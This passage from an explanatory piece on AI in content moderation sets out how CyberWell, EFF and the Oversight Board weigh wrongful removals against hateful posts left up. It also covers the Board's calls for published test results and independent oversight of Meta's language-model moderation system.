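CyberWell is more worried about what AI might leave up. Its October 2026 comment to the Oversight Board accepts that language models could handle large volumes of posts and leave more complex cases to people, but warns that coded language, jokes and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. CyberWell also wants platforms to apply their rules equally to accounts with large followings. In terms of the referral formula, EFF gives more weight to wrongful removals and CyberWell gives more to violations that stay up. The two could therefore agree about a model's accuracy and still want it to refer different memes.

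The Oversight Board supports some use of AI. In March 2026, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers from some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and called for independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions. The Board has a stake in that last recommendation, since it would be an obvious candidate to provide the oversight.

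The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public how platforms should route posts and when to escalate them to a person, but it didn't propose a rule in the announcement.
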